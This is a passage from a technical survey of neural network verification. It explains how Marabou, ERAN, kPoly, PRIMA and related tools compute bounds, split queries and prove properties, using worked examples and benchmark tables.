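The new lower bound on a₁ could have a further effect only by raising the lower bound of an input, which it does not do. It only gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ −0.9875, so either input can still be −1 if the other is large enough.

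The network reasoner can use the fact that neurons 1 and 2 are active throughout the region. Their outputs are x₁ + x₂ + 2 and x₁ + x₂ + 3, so the inputs cancel and z₄ = −4. This contradicts z₄ ≥ 0.05, which proves the query UNSAT without any splits, even though neuron 3 is still unstable.

The order of the two steps doesn't matter. If the network reasoner runs first, z₄ = −4 makes neuron 4 inactive, so a₄ = 0. The first output condition then becomes a₁ ≥ 3.5, which requires x₁ ≥ 0.5, while the second still requires x₁ ≤ 0.45.

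Forward propagation shows that a₄ = 0, which leaves y₁ in [0, 4] and y₂ in [0, 0.75]. These bounds alone don't settle the query, because both contain forbidden values and the intervals don't show that the two outputs need different values of x₁.

Simplex could also derive z₄ = −4. The first two equations give z₂ = z₁ + 1, and since both neurons are active, a₁ = z₁ and a₂ = z₂. Pivoting can combine these equations with the one for z₄ into a row whose only variable is z₄. The network reasoner gets the same result without pivoting. Unlike pivoting, it can also preserve part of a dependence across an unstable neuron.

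### The first results

The developers tested Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a time limit of one hour. They used a divide-and-conquer mode, which first gives a query five seconds. If the time runs out, the mode splits the query's input region into four parts and gives each part one and a half times as long.

With four processor cores, Marabou was generally faster than Planet, Ehlers's 2017 solver, but slower than ReluVal, though it was faster than ReluVal on some queries. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster than ReluVal on average, and both verifiers finished every query within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

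The developers concluded that Marabou needed more network-level reasoning, since such reasoning was central to ReluVal. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that reasoning. Marabou already used symbolic propagation, and the test included no run with the network reasoner switched off. Dividing the input region also suits ACAS Xu unusually well.

Marabou made limited use of symbolic propagation at first. In the 2020 experiments for *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, it turned symbolic propagation on only for queries with at most ten inputs. For images, it relied on interval deductions from single constraints.

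### Split-and-conquer

The same paper generalizes divide-and-conquer into a method called split-and-conquer. Marabou keeps a queue of subproblems with time limits and distributes them among parallel workers. A worker that runs out of time divides its subproblem and adds the parts to the queue with a longer limit.

Marabou loses the time it spends on a subproblem that times out, but the number of timeouts is limited. If the query is UNSAT, and Marabou starts with at least N subproblems and splits every subproblem that times out into N parts, fewer than one in N solver calls time out. Each timeout creates N new calls, so more calls must finish than time out. The experiments used N = 4.

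Marabou can divide a query by input ranges or by ReLU phases, and image queries require the latter. The choice of neuron matters because a bad split can leave a subproblem that takes as long as the original. Suppose one split creates subproblems that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another creates subproblems that take 150 and 160 seconds. The total is the same, but two parallel workers need 300 seconds for the first split and only 160 for the second.

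To predict which splits are balanced, Marabou computes the polarity of each unstable neuron from its bounds:

p = (l + u)/(u − l).

Polarity, p, lies between −1 and 1. A neuron with bounds of −1 and 9 has p = 0.8. Its active half keeps the wide range from 0 to 9, while its inactive half is probably much easier to solve. Marabou considers only the first 5% of the unstable neurons, because early neurons influence more of the network, and splits on the one with p closest to 0.

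Marabou also uses unbalanced neurons before the search begins, in a procedure called iterative propagation. It assumes that such a neuron is in its easier phase and gives the solver two seconds to refute this. If the answer is UNSAT, every counterexample must have the neuron in the other phase, so Marabou fixes that phase for the rest of the search. It goes through the unstable neurons repeatedly until a full pass fixes no new phases. Each attempt may use all the constraints and further splits, but its result is a single phase, which the search can use like any other.

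The team compared these options on 680 queries with a one-hour limit. They used ACAS Xu, digit classifiers and TinyTaxiNet, a group of networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. For an outside comparison, they ran Neurify, a successor to ReluVal that also solves linear programs. Every configuration except the first had eight cores. The table gives the total number of queries solved, SAT and UNSAT together.

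| | ACAS Xu (180) | TinyTaxiNet (200) | Digits (300) | All (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou on one core, undivided | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
| Division by input range | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Division by ReLU phase | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Input ranges for ACAS Xu, phases for images, with polarity choosing the first phase to try | 176 | 181 | 209 | 566 |
| The same with iterative propagation | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |
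| Neurify | 172 | 181 | 180 | 533 |

Dividing by input range worked so poorly for images that eight cores solved fewer queries than one core did on the undivided problem. Iterative propagation solved only eight more queries in total. It slowed down the easy ones, and its advantage appeared only after about 500 seconds. In a separate test on 120 queries, longer attempts settled more phases, but beyond eight seconds per neuron the extra preparation was no longer worthwhile.

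On five hard ACAS Xu queries, split-and-conquer's running time fell steadily as the number of cloud workers rose to more than a hundred, and it flattened only when a few minutes of work remained.

### Using the output condition in a network-level analysis

The analyses that start at the input region share a weakness: they compute the values that a neuron can take for any permitted input, when a verifier needs only those that lead to a forbidden output. Constraint-level deduction uses the output condition but may stall. For instance, let a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2] and let the forbidden outputs satisfy

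a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2 and a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0.

Neither inequality alone raises the lower bound of a₁ above 0. Adding them gives 2a₁ ≥ 2, so a₁ ≥ 1. A linear program that minimises a₁ under both inequalities finds this bound.

Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, developed this idea into forward-backward analysis. They wanted to verify Decima, a graph neural network that decides which job a computing cluster should run next. Decima represents the parts of each job as nodes and passes messages between them. Written out as ordinary layers, it has more than 100 layers, while most verifiers at the time were designed for fewer than 20. Small errors in the bounds can grow exponentially with depth, so forward propagation gives poor bounds near the output.

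The analysis starts with an ordinary forward pass, for which the team used DeepPoly, and then works back from the output. For each neuron, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values compatible with a forbidden output. These programs contain the weights of all later layers, a relaxation of their activation functions, and the bounds from the forward pass.

The next forward pass uses both sets of bounds and is at least as precise as the one before. If the two sets leave no possible value for some neuron, no permitted input leads to a forbidden output, so the property holds. In the team's small example, the inputs allow a hidden neuron to take values from −0.1 to 1, while a forbidden output requires its value to be at most −1.5. These ranges do not overlap, which proves the property without a split.

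The passes alternate until a round settles no new phase, which usually happens within six rounds. A mixed-integer solver then handles any query that remains, and the tighter bounds reduce its search. Solving two linear programs per neuron in every round takes a lot of computation, although a computer can process all the neurons of a layer in parallel. According to the team, this usually saves time overall on hard queries that would otherwise need a long search.

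They tested whether Decima is strategy-proof, meaning that users can't get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating what the jobs need. Decima was strategy-proof in many cases, but not all. Their system was considerably faster and more precise than alternatives based on earlier verifiers. Forward-backward analysis accounts for only some of the gain, because the system also combined similar nodes and reused parts of the encoding between scheduling steps.

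### Marabou 2.0: network-level reasoning at every search state

Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe a thoroughly revised version of the verifier. Its network reasoner offers seven analyses, which differ greatly in cost:

| Analysis | How it finds bounds or phases | External solver |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | One interval per neuron, layer by layer | No |
| Symbolic propagation | Linear expressions in the inputs | No |
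| DeepPoly/CROWN | Backward substitution | No |
| Linear programming | Smallest and largest value of each neuron under the relaxation | Yes |
| Forward-backward analysis | Linear programs that include the output condition | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | Smallest and largest value with exact activation functions | Yes |
| Iterative propagation | Short attempts to refute one phase of a neuron | Yes |

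Marabou's default network reasoner is DeepPoly/CROWN. Marabou runs it whenever the search reaches a new state, for example after a split, starting from the bounds that hold in that state, and passes any tighter bounds straight back to the search. This exchange is much more regular than in 2019, when heuristics determined when the network reasoner ran.

Marabou infers the layout of the layers from the linear and activation constraints, so the user doesn't have to describe it. It starts the network reasoner only if this inference succeeds. Otherwise, it still makes deductions from single constraints.

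This makes the network reasoner useful for queries that don't consist of one ordinary network. To find out whether a robot can get stuck in a loop, researchers encoded one copy of its controller for each time step, added equations for the robot's movement between steps, and required the final state to equal the first. Marabou recognised the chain of controllers as one long network and propagated bounds through it. It found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and researchers later observed such loops in the real world. Marabou also recovered the structure of Decima from constraints that users had written by hand.

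### Splits as changes of bounds

During search, Marabou 2.0 represents each split using only bounds. It can do this because of the variable t = a − z from the previous section. The bound t ≤ 0 selects the active phase of a ReLU, and a ≤ 0 selects the inactive phase. The older version added equations when it split, which forced the simplex core to recompute its rows from scratch. Wu and colleagues found that avoiding this cut the simplex core's running time by more than half.

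Marabou now stores each bound and phase with the search depth at which it was recorded. When the search leaves a branch, the storage restores the earlier values automatically. This matters for the exchange of bounds because a bound that the network reasoner derives after a split may be false in the other branch. Marabou also no longer has to save all the rows at every split, which greatly reduces memory use. The developers adopted this storage partly to prepare Marabou to learn from conflicts, as general SMT solvers do.

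Marabou 2.0 also deduces more before the search begins. It repeatedly applies interval deductions to all constraints, removes activation constraints that have become linear, and merges variables that must be equal. The first version already propagated bounds this way, but this could take up much of the running time. A better data structure made the step about 60 times faster.

### DeepSoI: minimising the error of all ReLUs together

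At each search state, Marabou 2.0 by default replaces the separate ReLU repairs of Reluplex with DeepSoI, the procedure from *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. It works on the triangle relaxation, in which a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. The error of neuron i is

Eᵢ = min(aᵢ − zᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term is zero if the neuron satisfies the equation for its active phase, and the second is zero if it satisfies the equation for its inactive phase. For z = 1 and a = 1.5, the terms are 0.5 and 1.5, so the error is 0.5. No error can be negative inside the triangle, so if the errors sum to zero, every ReLU is satisfied and the solution is a real counterexample.

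Linear programming can't minimise this sum directly because of the minimum in each term. DeepSoI therefore chooses either aᵢ − zᵢ or aᵢ for each neuron. The sum of the chosen terms is a linear cost c, which a linear program can minimise. With n ReLUs there are 2ⁿ such choices, so DeepSoI searches through them at random:

1. It solves the relaxation once and chooses the term that fits the solution for each neuron.
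2. It minimises the resulting cost. If the minimum is zero, the query is SAT.
3. Otherwise, it switches the term of one randomly chosen neuron and minimises the new cost, c′.
4. It always accepts a decrease, and accepts an increase with probability exp(−β(c′ − c)), where β is a constant.

Accepting an occasional increase helps the search leave a choice whose value is lower than all its neighbours' but still above zero. In the experiments β was 10, so DeepSoI accepted an increase of 0.1 with a probability of about 37%. It stopped after two rejected switches, and Marabou then split on a neuron.

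Marabou also uses the search to help choose that neuron. DeepSoI records how much each switch changes the minimum cost and gives recent changes more weight. Marabou then splits on the neuron with the largest recorded effect. Near the top of the search tree, where it has few records, it uses a fixed order.

The experiments show how much each part of the method contributes, since every configuration started from the same DeepPoly bounds. Of the 990 queries from the previous section, ordinary linear programs with case splits solved 463. Adding DeepSoI with the same rule for choosing splits raised this to 711, and switching to the new rule, which completes the method, raised it to 730. A greedy search that accepted increases only when it was stuck solved 721. Gurobi solved 673 with an exact mixed-integer encoding, and ERAN, a verifier based on DeepPoly and similar analyses, solved 663 in its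 better configuration.

ERAN solved more queries when the time limit was below about 30 seconds, probably because DeepSoI spends longer at each state before it splits. In a comparison with two processes each, two versions of DeepSoI together solved 742 queries and ERAN solved 673. The two did about equally well on unsatisfiable queries, and most of the difference came from satisfiable ones, which fits DeepSoI's purpose of searching for counterexamples.

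The random choices also allow another way to use several processors. In Marabou 2.0's portfolio mode, each worker tries the whole query with a different random seed, and the answer is SAT if any worker finds a solution.

### How much faster Marabou became

In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues compare the new version with an early one that already had symbolic propagation. They ran each version on 745 queries from four applications, including the robot controllers, using one core for up to an hour. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 MB.

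Marabou ran without an external solver in this test, so it did not use the four network-level analyses that need the most computation. The remaining gain comes from the combination of DeepPoly, DeepSoI, splits that need less computation, and faster preprocessing. The comparison measures the overall improvement between the two versions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of exchanging bounds more often.

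The developers also entered this combination in competitions. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* lists Marabou's 2024 entry as a CPU program that used DeepSoI, network-level propagation and split-and-conquer. Users can instead configure Marabou to pass the query to Gurobi after preprocessing and network-level analysis, since Gurobi and Marabou's own search often solve different queries.

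### Luna: a faster source of bounds

The α-CROWN method tunes the slope α of each unstable neuron's lower line instead of choosing it by a fixed rule. Its most widely used implementation, auto_LiRPA, is a Python library, so C++ solvers such as Marabou can't call it without extra work and start-up time. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) present a C++ implementation that developers can link directly into such solvers.

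Luna first uses intervals to find the unstable neurons and then runs the usual backward substitution. It repeats the whole calculation and adjusts the slopes after each round by gradient descent, which moves every slope a little in the direction that improves the output bound.

Tuning the slopes can loosen the bounds of hidden neurons, because it optimizes only the output bounds. Luna therefore keeps the tightest bounds it has found for each hidden neuron and uses them in later rounds. It still adjusts the slopes as if it had used the newly calculated bounds, so a poor round doesn't stop the slopes from improving later. The slopes that give the best lower bound on an output seldom give the best upper bound, so Luna tunes a separate set for each.

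LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 groups of queries from the 2025 verification competition. Both programs made 20 rounds of adjustments and had 300 seconds per query. On 40 processor cores, Luna completed its analysis for 1,974 of 2,004 queries and auto_LiRPA for 1,887. Luna's average bounds were tighter in five groups, equal in four and slightly looser in two. With a graphics processor (GPU), both programs completed every query, and Luna was mostly two to three times as fast.

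The CPU times suggest two separate advantages:

| | Luna, seconds per query | auto_LiRPA, seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1.41 | 6.19 |
| Sentence classifiers | 0.47 | 5.10 |
| Test networks for verifiers | 0.51 | 5.13 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 44.88 | 136.59 |

In the first three groups, the difference is always between 4.6 and 4.8 seconds, so most of it is probably start-up time. The image classifiers take much longer, and there Luna must also be saving time in the calculation itself.

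The second advantage would matter more for Marabou, because a search starts its bound propagator once but may call it at thousands of states, each time with slightly different bounds. Luna could also add GPU support, which Marabou's network reasoner lacked in version 2.0. LeCates and Wu name Marabou as a verifier that could include Luna, but in their experiments they run Luna as a separate program on complete queries. They don't measure how many splits Luna's tighter bounds would avoid, or whether avoiding them would make up for the extra time at each state.

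## ERAN and partial multi-neuron relaxation: joint constraints in incomplete analysis

Tuning the slopes, as Luna does, can improve a bound only up to a limit, because each slope still belongs to the relaxation of a single neuron. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, worked out this limit and measured how far it is from the true answer. A verifier can get closer by calculating the bounds of some neurons exactly or by relating several neurons in one inequality, and ERAN, developed at ETH Zurich, does both.

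### The limit of single-neuron relaxation

The triangle is the tightest linear relaxation of one ReLU. Linear constraints that allow two points also allow the line segment between them, and the segments between points on the ReLU's graph fill exactly the triangle. A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately therefore gets its tightest possible bounds by solving linear programs over the full triangles. Since the triangles depend on l and u, it must solve two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before it bounds the output. DeepPoly and CROWN approximate these bounds with far less computation.

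Some verifiers use a dual formulation instead. They remove the network's equations as constraints and add each equation's violation, times a multiplier, to the objective. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the output. This approach can keep the exact activation functions, but Salman and colleagues prove that the limit still applies. For ReLUs and most other common activation functions, even the best multipliers give the same bound as the linear programs. This is because the added terms are linear, and a linear function has the same minimum over the ReLU's graph as over the triangle around it.

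To measure the effect, the team solved all these linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time across the experiments. One experiment concerned the robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as given or after some permitted perturbation. A verifier gives an upper bound on this share because it counts every image it cannot prove robust as a possible error. A mixed-integer solver, given an hour per image, provided both lower and upper bounds on the true value. The table shows the results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

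| Training | ε | True robust error | Bound from the best single-neuron relaxation | Bound from a fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On perturbed images | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the second row, the mixed-integer solver proved 65.6% of the images robust and the best single-neuron relaxation proved 38.4%. At least 27% of the images were therefore robust but could not be proved so by any method that relaxes neurons separately. In the third row, most of the gap disappears because training had kept the relaxation tight. The limit matters most for networks trained without verification in mind.

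The second experiment looked for the largest ε at which an image is still robust. On digit classifiers with the first two kinds of training, an attack needed perturbations 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the relaxation could prove harmless. Some of this gap may be due to the attack, which doesn't always find the smallest harmful perturbation. The team also tested only ten images per dataset.

### RefineZono: exact bounds for selected neurons

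RefineZono, the system Singh, Gehr and colleagues present in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), reduces the build-up of relaxation errors from layer to layer. It pauses ordinary bound propagation between layers, uses a solver to compute tighter bounds on individual neurons, and continues with those bounds.

The underlying analysis, DeepZ, relaxes an unstable ReLU to a band between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). RefineZono runs DeepZ up to a layer's weighted sums, then uses the solver to compute a neuron's smallest and largest values under all the constraints up to that layer. DeepZ uses these values as the new l and u, which can narrow the band. If they fix the neuron's phase, no band is needed. The first layer needs no refinement because DeepZ's bounds for its weighted sums are already exact.

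The team's example has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂,
z₃ = a₁ − a₂ + 1, z₄ = a₁ − a₂ − 1,
y₁ = 2a₃ + a₄ + 1.25, y₂ = a₃ − a₄ + 1.

The property is that y₁ is always greater than y₂. DeepZ alone finds y₁ ≥ 1.65 and y₂ ≤ 3.6, which doesn't prove it. RefineZono first calls a mixed-integer solver for the second layer:

| | DeepZ | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|
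| z₃ | [0.5, 3] | [1, 3] |
| z₄ | [−1.5, 1] | [−1, 1] |

For the outputs, it solves linear programs over the triangles. Neuron 3 is active, so a₃ = z₃ ≥ 1, and since a₄ ≥ 0, it follows that y₁ ≥ 3.25. The other lower edge of the triangle gives a₄ ≥ z₄ = z₃ − 2, so y₂ ≤ z₃ − (z₃ − 2) + 1 = 3. This proves the property. (Backward substitution would have proved it at once, because y₁ − y₂ = a₃ + 2a₄ + 0.25. The example is only meant to show how the refinement works.)

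Mixed-integer programs take longer to solve in deeper layers because they contain every earlier ReLU. RefineZono therefore uses them in the early layers and linear programs in later ones. It also limits the time spent on each mixed-integer program. A solver that stops early still returns a valid bound, though perhaps not the tightest one.

RefineZono spends most of its time on neurons whose values are uncertain and strongly affect the next layer. To find them, it skips neurons already known to be inactive and ranks the others in two ways, by the width of their bounds and by the total size of their outgoing weights. It adds the two ranks to decide how much time each neuron gets.

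On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, RefineZono verified images in 14 minutes that the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake had not finished verifying after several days. Singh and colleagues expected even better results from replacing DeepZ with DeepPoly, which often gives tighter bounds.

### Two neurons in one inequality

RefineZono's solver returns only an interval for each neuron, so the next relaxation still treats the neurons of a layer as independent. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) presents the k-ReLU method, which relaxes k neurons of the same layer together.

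Their illustration uses two neurons that have appeared before:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

Plotted with z₁ on one axis and z₂ on the other, the possible pairs form a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Its four sides are

z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2, z₂ − z₁ ≤ 2, −z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2.

Intervals know only that both values lie in [−2, 2], which is a square of twice the area. It includes the impossible corner (2, 2), where a₁ + a₂ would be 4. The separate triangles have to cover the whole square. A joint relaxation needs to cover only the diamond, and it adds the inequality

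2a₁ + 2a₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2.

To check it, insert the values of a₁ and a₂ for each combination of phases:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | The left-hand side becomes |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | z₁ + z₂ |
| active | inactive | z₁ − z₂ |
| inactive | active | z₂ − z₁ |
| inactive | inactive | −z₁ − z₂ |

Each side of the diamond limits one of these expressions to 2, so the inequality holds whichever phases the neurons are in. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the inequality gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum. The triangles give a maximum of 3, reached at z₁ = z₂ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1.5. At that point the left-hand side of the joint inequality is 4, above its limit of 2.

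The team attaches an output y = a₁ + 2a₂ to these neurons and asks whether it can exceed 4. The triangles give y ≤ 5. With the joint inequality,

y = (a₁ + a₂) + a₂ ≤ (1 + x₁) + (½z₂ + 1) = 2 + 1½x₁ − ½x₂ ≤ 4,

so the property holds.

The gain comes entirely from the sides of the diamond. If z₁ and z₂ could take any pair of values in the square, the joint relaxation would be no tighter than the two triangles together. The method therefore first needs network-level analysis to find how the neurons' inputs depend on each other.

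### kPoly: from groups of neurons back to DeepPoly

Singh and colleagues combined k-ReLU with DeepPoly in a verifier called kPoly, which is part of ERAN. It processes a group of k neurons as follows:

1. DeepPoly bounds every sum and difference of the neurons' pre-activations, such as z₁ + z₂ or z₁ − z₃. With coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, there are 3ᵏ − 1 such bounds, or 8 for two neurons and 26 for three.
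2. kPoly divides the region that these bounds describe into 2ᵏ parts, one for each combination of phases.
3. It computes the smallest set of linear constraints that contains all the parts. This set is called their convex hull.
4. It adds these constraints to a linear program and minimises and maximises the pre-activations of the next layer. DeepPoly continues with the resulting bounds.

The last step is optional. On the larger networks, kPoly uses the joint constraints only in a final linear program for the property, and only if DeepPoly can't prove the property alone. Where kPoly does refine the hidden layers, it passes only tighter intervals to DeepPoly and keeps the joint constraints in the linear program, because DeepPoly can store only one lower and one upper line per neuron.

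The convex hull becomes harder to compute as k grows. For each group of five neurons, kPoly instead computes the hulls of the ten groups of three it contains and uses all the resulting constraints together. It groups neurons with large triangle relaxations together, though this seems to matter little. In a test on 100 images, kPoly verified 35 with this rule and 34 with random groups.

The table gives the number of images verified on five of the nine networks in the main experiment.

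| Network | Correctly classified | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 100 neurons | 960 | 160 | 312 | 441 |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200 neurons | 950 | 259 | 316 | 506 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 980 | 158 | 179 | 347 |
| Digits, large convolutional, trained to be robust | 929 | 711 | 648 | 736 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained to be robust | 290 | 243 | 243 | 245 |

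kPoly verified the most images on all nine networks, and it was usually faster than RefineZono. On the nine-layer network it took about eight minutes per image and RefineZono about fourteen, while DeepPoly needed less than a second. RefineZono's result on the large convolutional network is lower than DeepPoly's, which fits the expectation that DeepZ is the weaker starting point. The gains are small for the networks trained to be robust, as the experiments of Salman and colleagues would suggest.

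These totals reflect both the joint constraints and the solver. A separate test on the small convolutional network comes closer to isolating the effect of the joint constraints. Of the first 100 images, kPoly verified 20 with single-neuron triangles and 35 with joint constraints. The single-neuron version isn't quite the strongest possible, though, because it takes the bounds of the hidden neurons from DeepPoly instead of solving a linear program for each.

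On the nine-layer network, analyzing neurons in groups of three instead of one at a time reduced the volume of the box that contains all possible outputs by a factor of about 1.5 billion. The box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, so each output's range became about eight times narrower on average.

### PRIMA, and a tighter relaxation of one neuron

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) made joint constraints more widely usable by approximating the convex hulls instead of computing them exactly, and by handling any non-linear activation function. Compared with earlier work, it verified up to 14% more images on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a realistic network for autonomous driving within a few minutes.

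A verifier can also get past the limit without joint constraints. The triangle relates a neuron's output to its weighted sum z, but a relaxation can also relate it to the separate terms in that sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes this route. In the diamond example, a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) satisfies both

a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

Averaging the inequalities a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ gives the triangle's upper line, a₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1. Similarly, a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding this to a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, the same exact bound as the joint constraint. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation method based on this relaxation verified more than the strongest method within the limit of Salman and colleagues.

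### Partial multi-neuron relaxation in Marabou

kPoly and PRIMA compute joint constraints for groups throughout the network, which takes a lot of time. Shmuel and Katz compute them for only two or three neurons at a time and call this partial multi-neuron relaxation. They choose the neurons with a rule borrowed from branch and bound, because neurons that are worth splitting on are also good candidates for a joint constraint.

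Their extension of Marabou works in rounds:

1. DeepPoly computes bounds and relaxations for all neurons. If they already rule out every forbidden output, the query is UNSAT.
2. Marabou estimates the range of the output under each phase of every unstable neuron and combines these ranges into a score. It picks the layer with the highest total score and takes the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.
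3. It forms sums and differences of the neurons' relaxation errors, meaning the distances between their outputs and their upper or lower lines, and finds an upper bound for each. To do so, it bounds the expression separately for every combination of phases and keeps the largest result, which holds whichever combination occurs.
4. It adds these joint bounds to the linear programs of forward-backward analysis and tightens the bounds of all neurons.

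Marabou stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round changes nothing. In the third step, it improves the dual variables by gradient descent. It can stop at any time because all values of these variables give valid bounds. Two neurons require four combinations of signs, three require 20, and four would require 72, so the experiments used at most three neurons at a time.

### A proof with one joint bound

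The paper's example has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Its first layer uses absolute values and its second layer uses ReLUs:

z₁ = x₁ + 1, z₂ = 2x₁ − 3x₂, z₃ = x₂, with a = |z|,
z₄ = a₁ + a₂ − a₃, z₅ = 2 − a₁ + a₂ − 5a₃, with a = max(0, z),
y = 26.1 − a₄ − 3a₅.

The forbidden outputs are y < 0. DeepPoly finds that a₁ lies in [0, 2], a₂ in [0, 5], a₃ in [0, 1], z₄ in [−1, 7] and z₅ in [−5, 7]. It computes an output range of [−0.15, 40.1], so it narrowly fails to prove the property.

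For this example, Shmuel and Katz use a simpler score, the width of each neuron's bounds. The unstable neurons 4 and 5 score 8 and 12, for a total of 20. Neurons 2 and 3, in the first layer, score 10 and 2, for a total of 12, so Marabou chooses neurons 4 and 5. It computes eight joint bounds, four relative to the neurons' upper lines and four relative to their lower lines. One of the eight is enough for the proof.

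The upper lines of the two triangles are

a₄ ≤ ⅞z₄ + ⅞ and a₅ ≤ (7/12)z₅ + 35/12.

Let e₄ = a₄ − ⅞z₄ and e₅ = a₅ − (7/12)z₅. Taken separately, the lines give e₄ + e₅ ≤ ⅞ + 35/12 ≈ 3.79. Each error is largest when its z is at an end of its range, but z₄ and z₅ can't reach those ends together. For example, z₄ = 7 requires a₁ = 2, while z₅ = 7 requires a₁ = 0.

The joint bound takes this into account. If both neurons are active, then a₄ = z₄ and a₅ = z₅, so

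e₄ + e₅ = ⅛z₄ + (5/12)z₅ = 5/6 − (7/24)a₁ + (13/24)a₂ − (53/24)a₃.

This is largest for a₁ = 0, a₂ = 5 and a₃ = 0, where it equals 3.54. The same calculation for the other phases gives:

| Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Upper bound on e₄ + e₅ |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | 3.54 |
| active | inactive | 3.04 |
| inactive | active | 0.83 |
| inactive | inactive | 2.63 |

So e₄ + e₅ is at most 3.54 in every case. (The paper's appendix also lists 3.07 for the same expression, probably because of a misprinted sign, since 3.54 is the value that leads to its final result.)

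The output contains a₄ once and a₅ three times, so the final linear program can use the joint bound once and neuron 5's own upper line for the other two copies of a₅. The joint bound is 0.25 lower than the two separate lines allow, which raises the lower bound on y from −0.15 to 0.1. The output is therefore never negative, so the query is UNSAT.

The upper bound on y also falls, from 40.1 to 26.1. DeepPoly had used the lower lines a₄ ≥ z₄ and a₅ ≥ z₅, and the final step also uses a₄ ≥ 0 and a₅ ≥ 0, which directly give y ≤ 26.1 without the joint bounds. The exact range of y is [12.1, 26.1], so the lower bound is still loose, but it's tight enough for this query.

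Shmuel and Katz also built a full version that computes joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons. On this network, it needs 12 joint bounds instead of 8 and gives the same output range.

### Results on six digit classifiers

The experiments covered 344 local robustness queries on six digit classifiers with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, with a time limit of 235 minutes per query. The networks use various activation functions, including the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved, SAT and UNSAT combined, with each method of computing the initial bounds.

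| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Joint bounds for selected neurons | Joint bounds for nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| *All piecewise-linear networks* | *272* | *174* | *245* | *40* |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
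| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| *All networks* | *344* | *202* | *301* | *94* |

Marabou solved 99 more queries with the selected joint bounds than with DeepPoly's bounds, but 65 of these came from the network with eight layers of 100 neurons. On the network with sign and maximum functions, Marabou solved the same number with either set of bounds.

The full version usually ran out of time, except on the network with multiplication and softmax. There it solved all 36 queries, while the partial version solved 29. The full version took an average of 108 minutes per query, and the partial version took less than a minute for those it solved, so the additional constraints can help if there is enough time to compute them.

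Marabou solved 273 queries when it picked the neurons at random, so the scoring rule accounts for 28 of the 99 additional queries. All 28 come from two networks, the one with sign and maximum functions and the one with multiplication and softmax. With forward-backward analysis but no joint bounds, Marabou solved 194 queries, eight fewer than with DeepPoly alone, so the linear programs alone don't explain the improvement. Marabou already solved 298 queries after a single round, so repeating the procedure adds little.

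The average time per solved query fell from 751 to 619 seconds, but the two averages cover different sets of queries. On many easy queries, Marabou was faster with DeepPoly, because the time spent on joint bounds was wasted.

Even the partial version takes too long to run at every node of the search tree, so Marabou runs it only once, before the search begins, and uses DeepPoly after each split. The search receives the tightened bounds of individual neurons but not the joint bounds. The third step can also show that a combination of phases is impossible, but Marabou doesn't use this information yet.

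## Venus and lookahead: deriving one neuron's phase from another's

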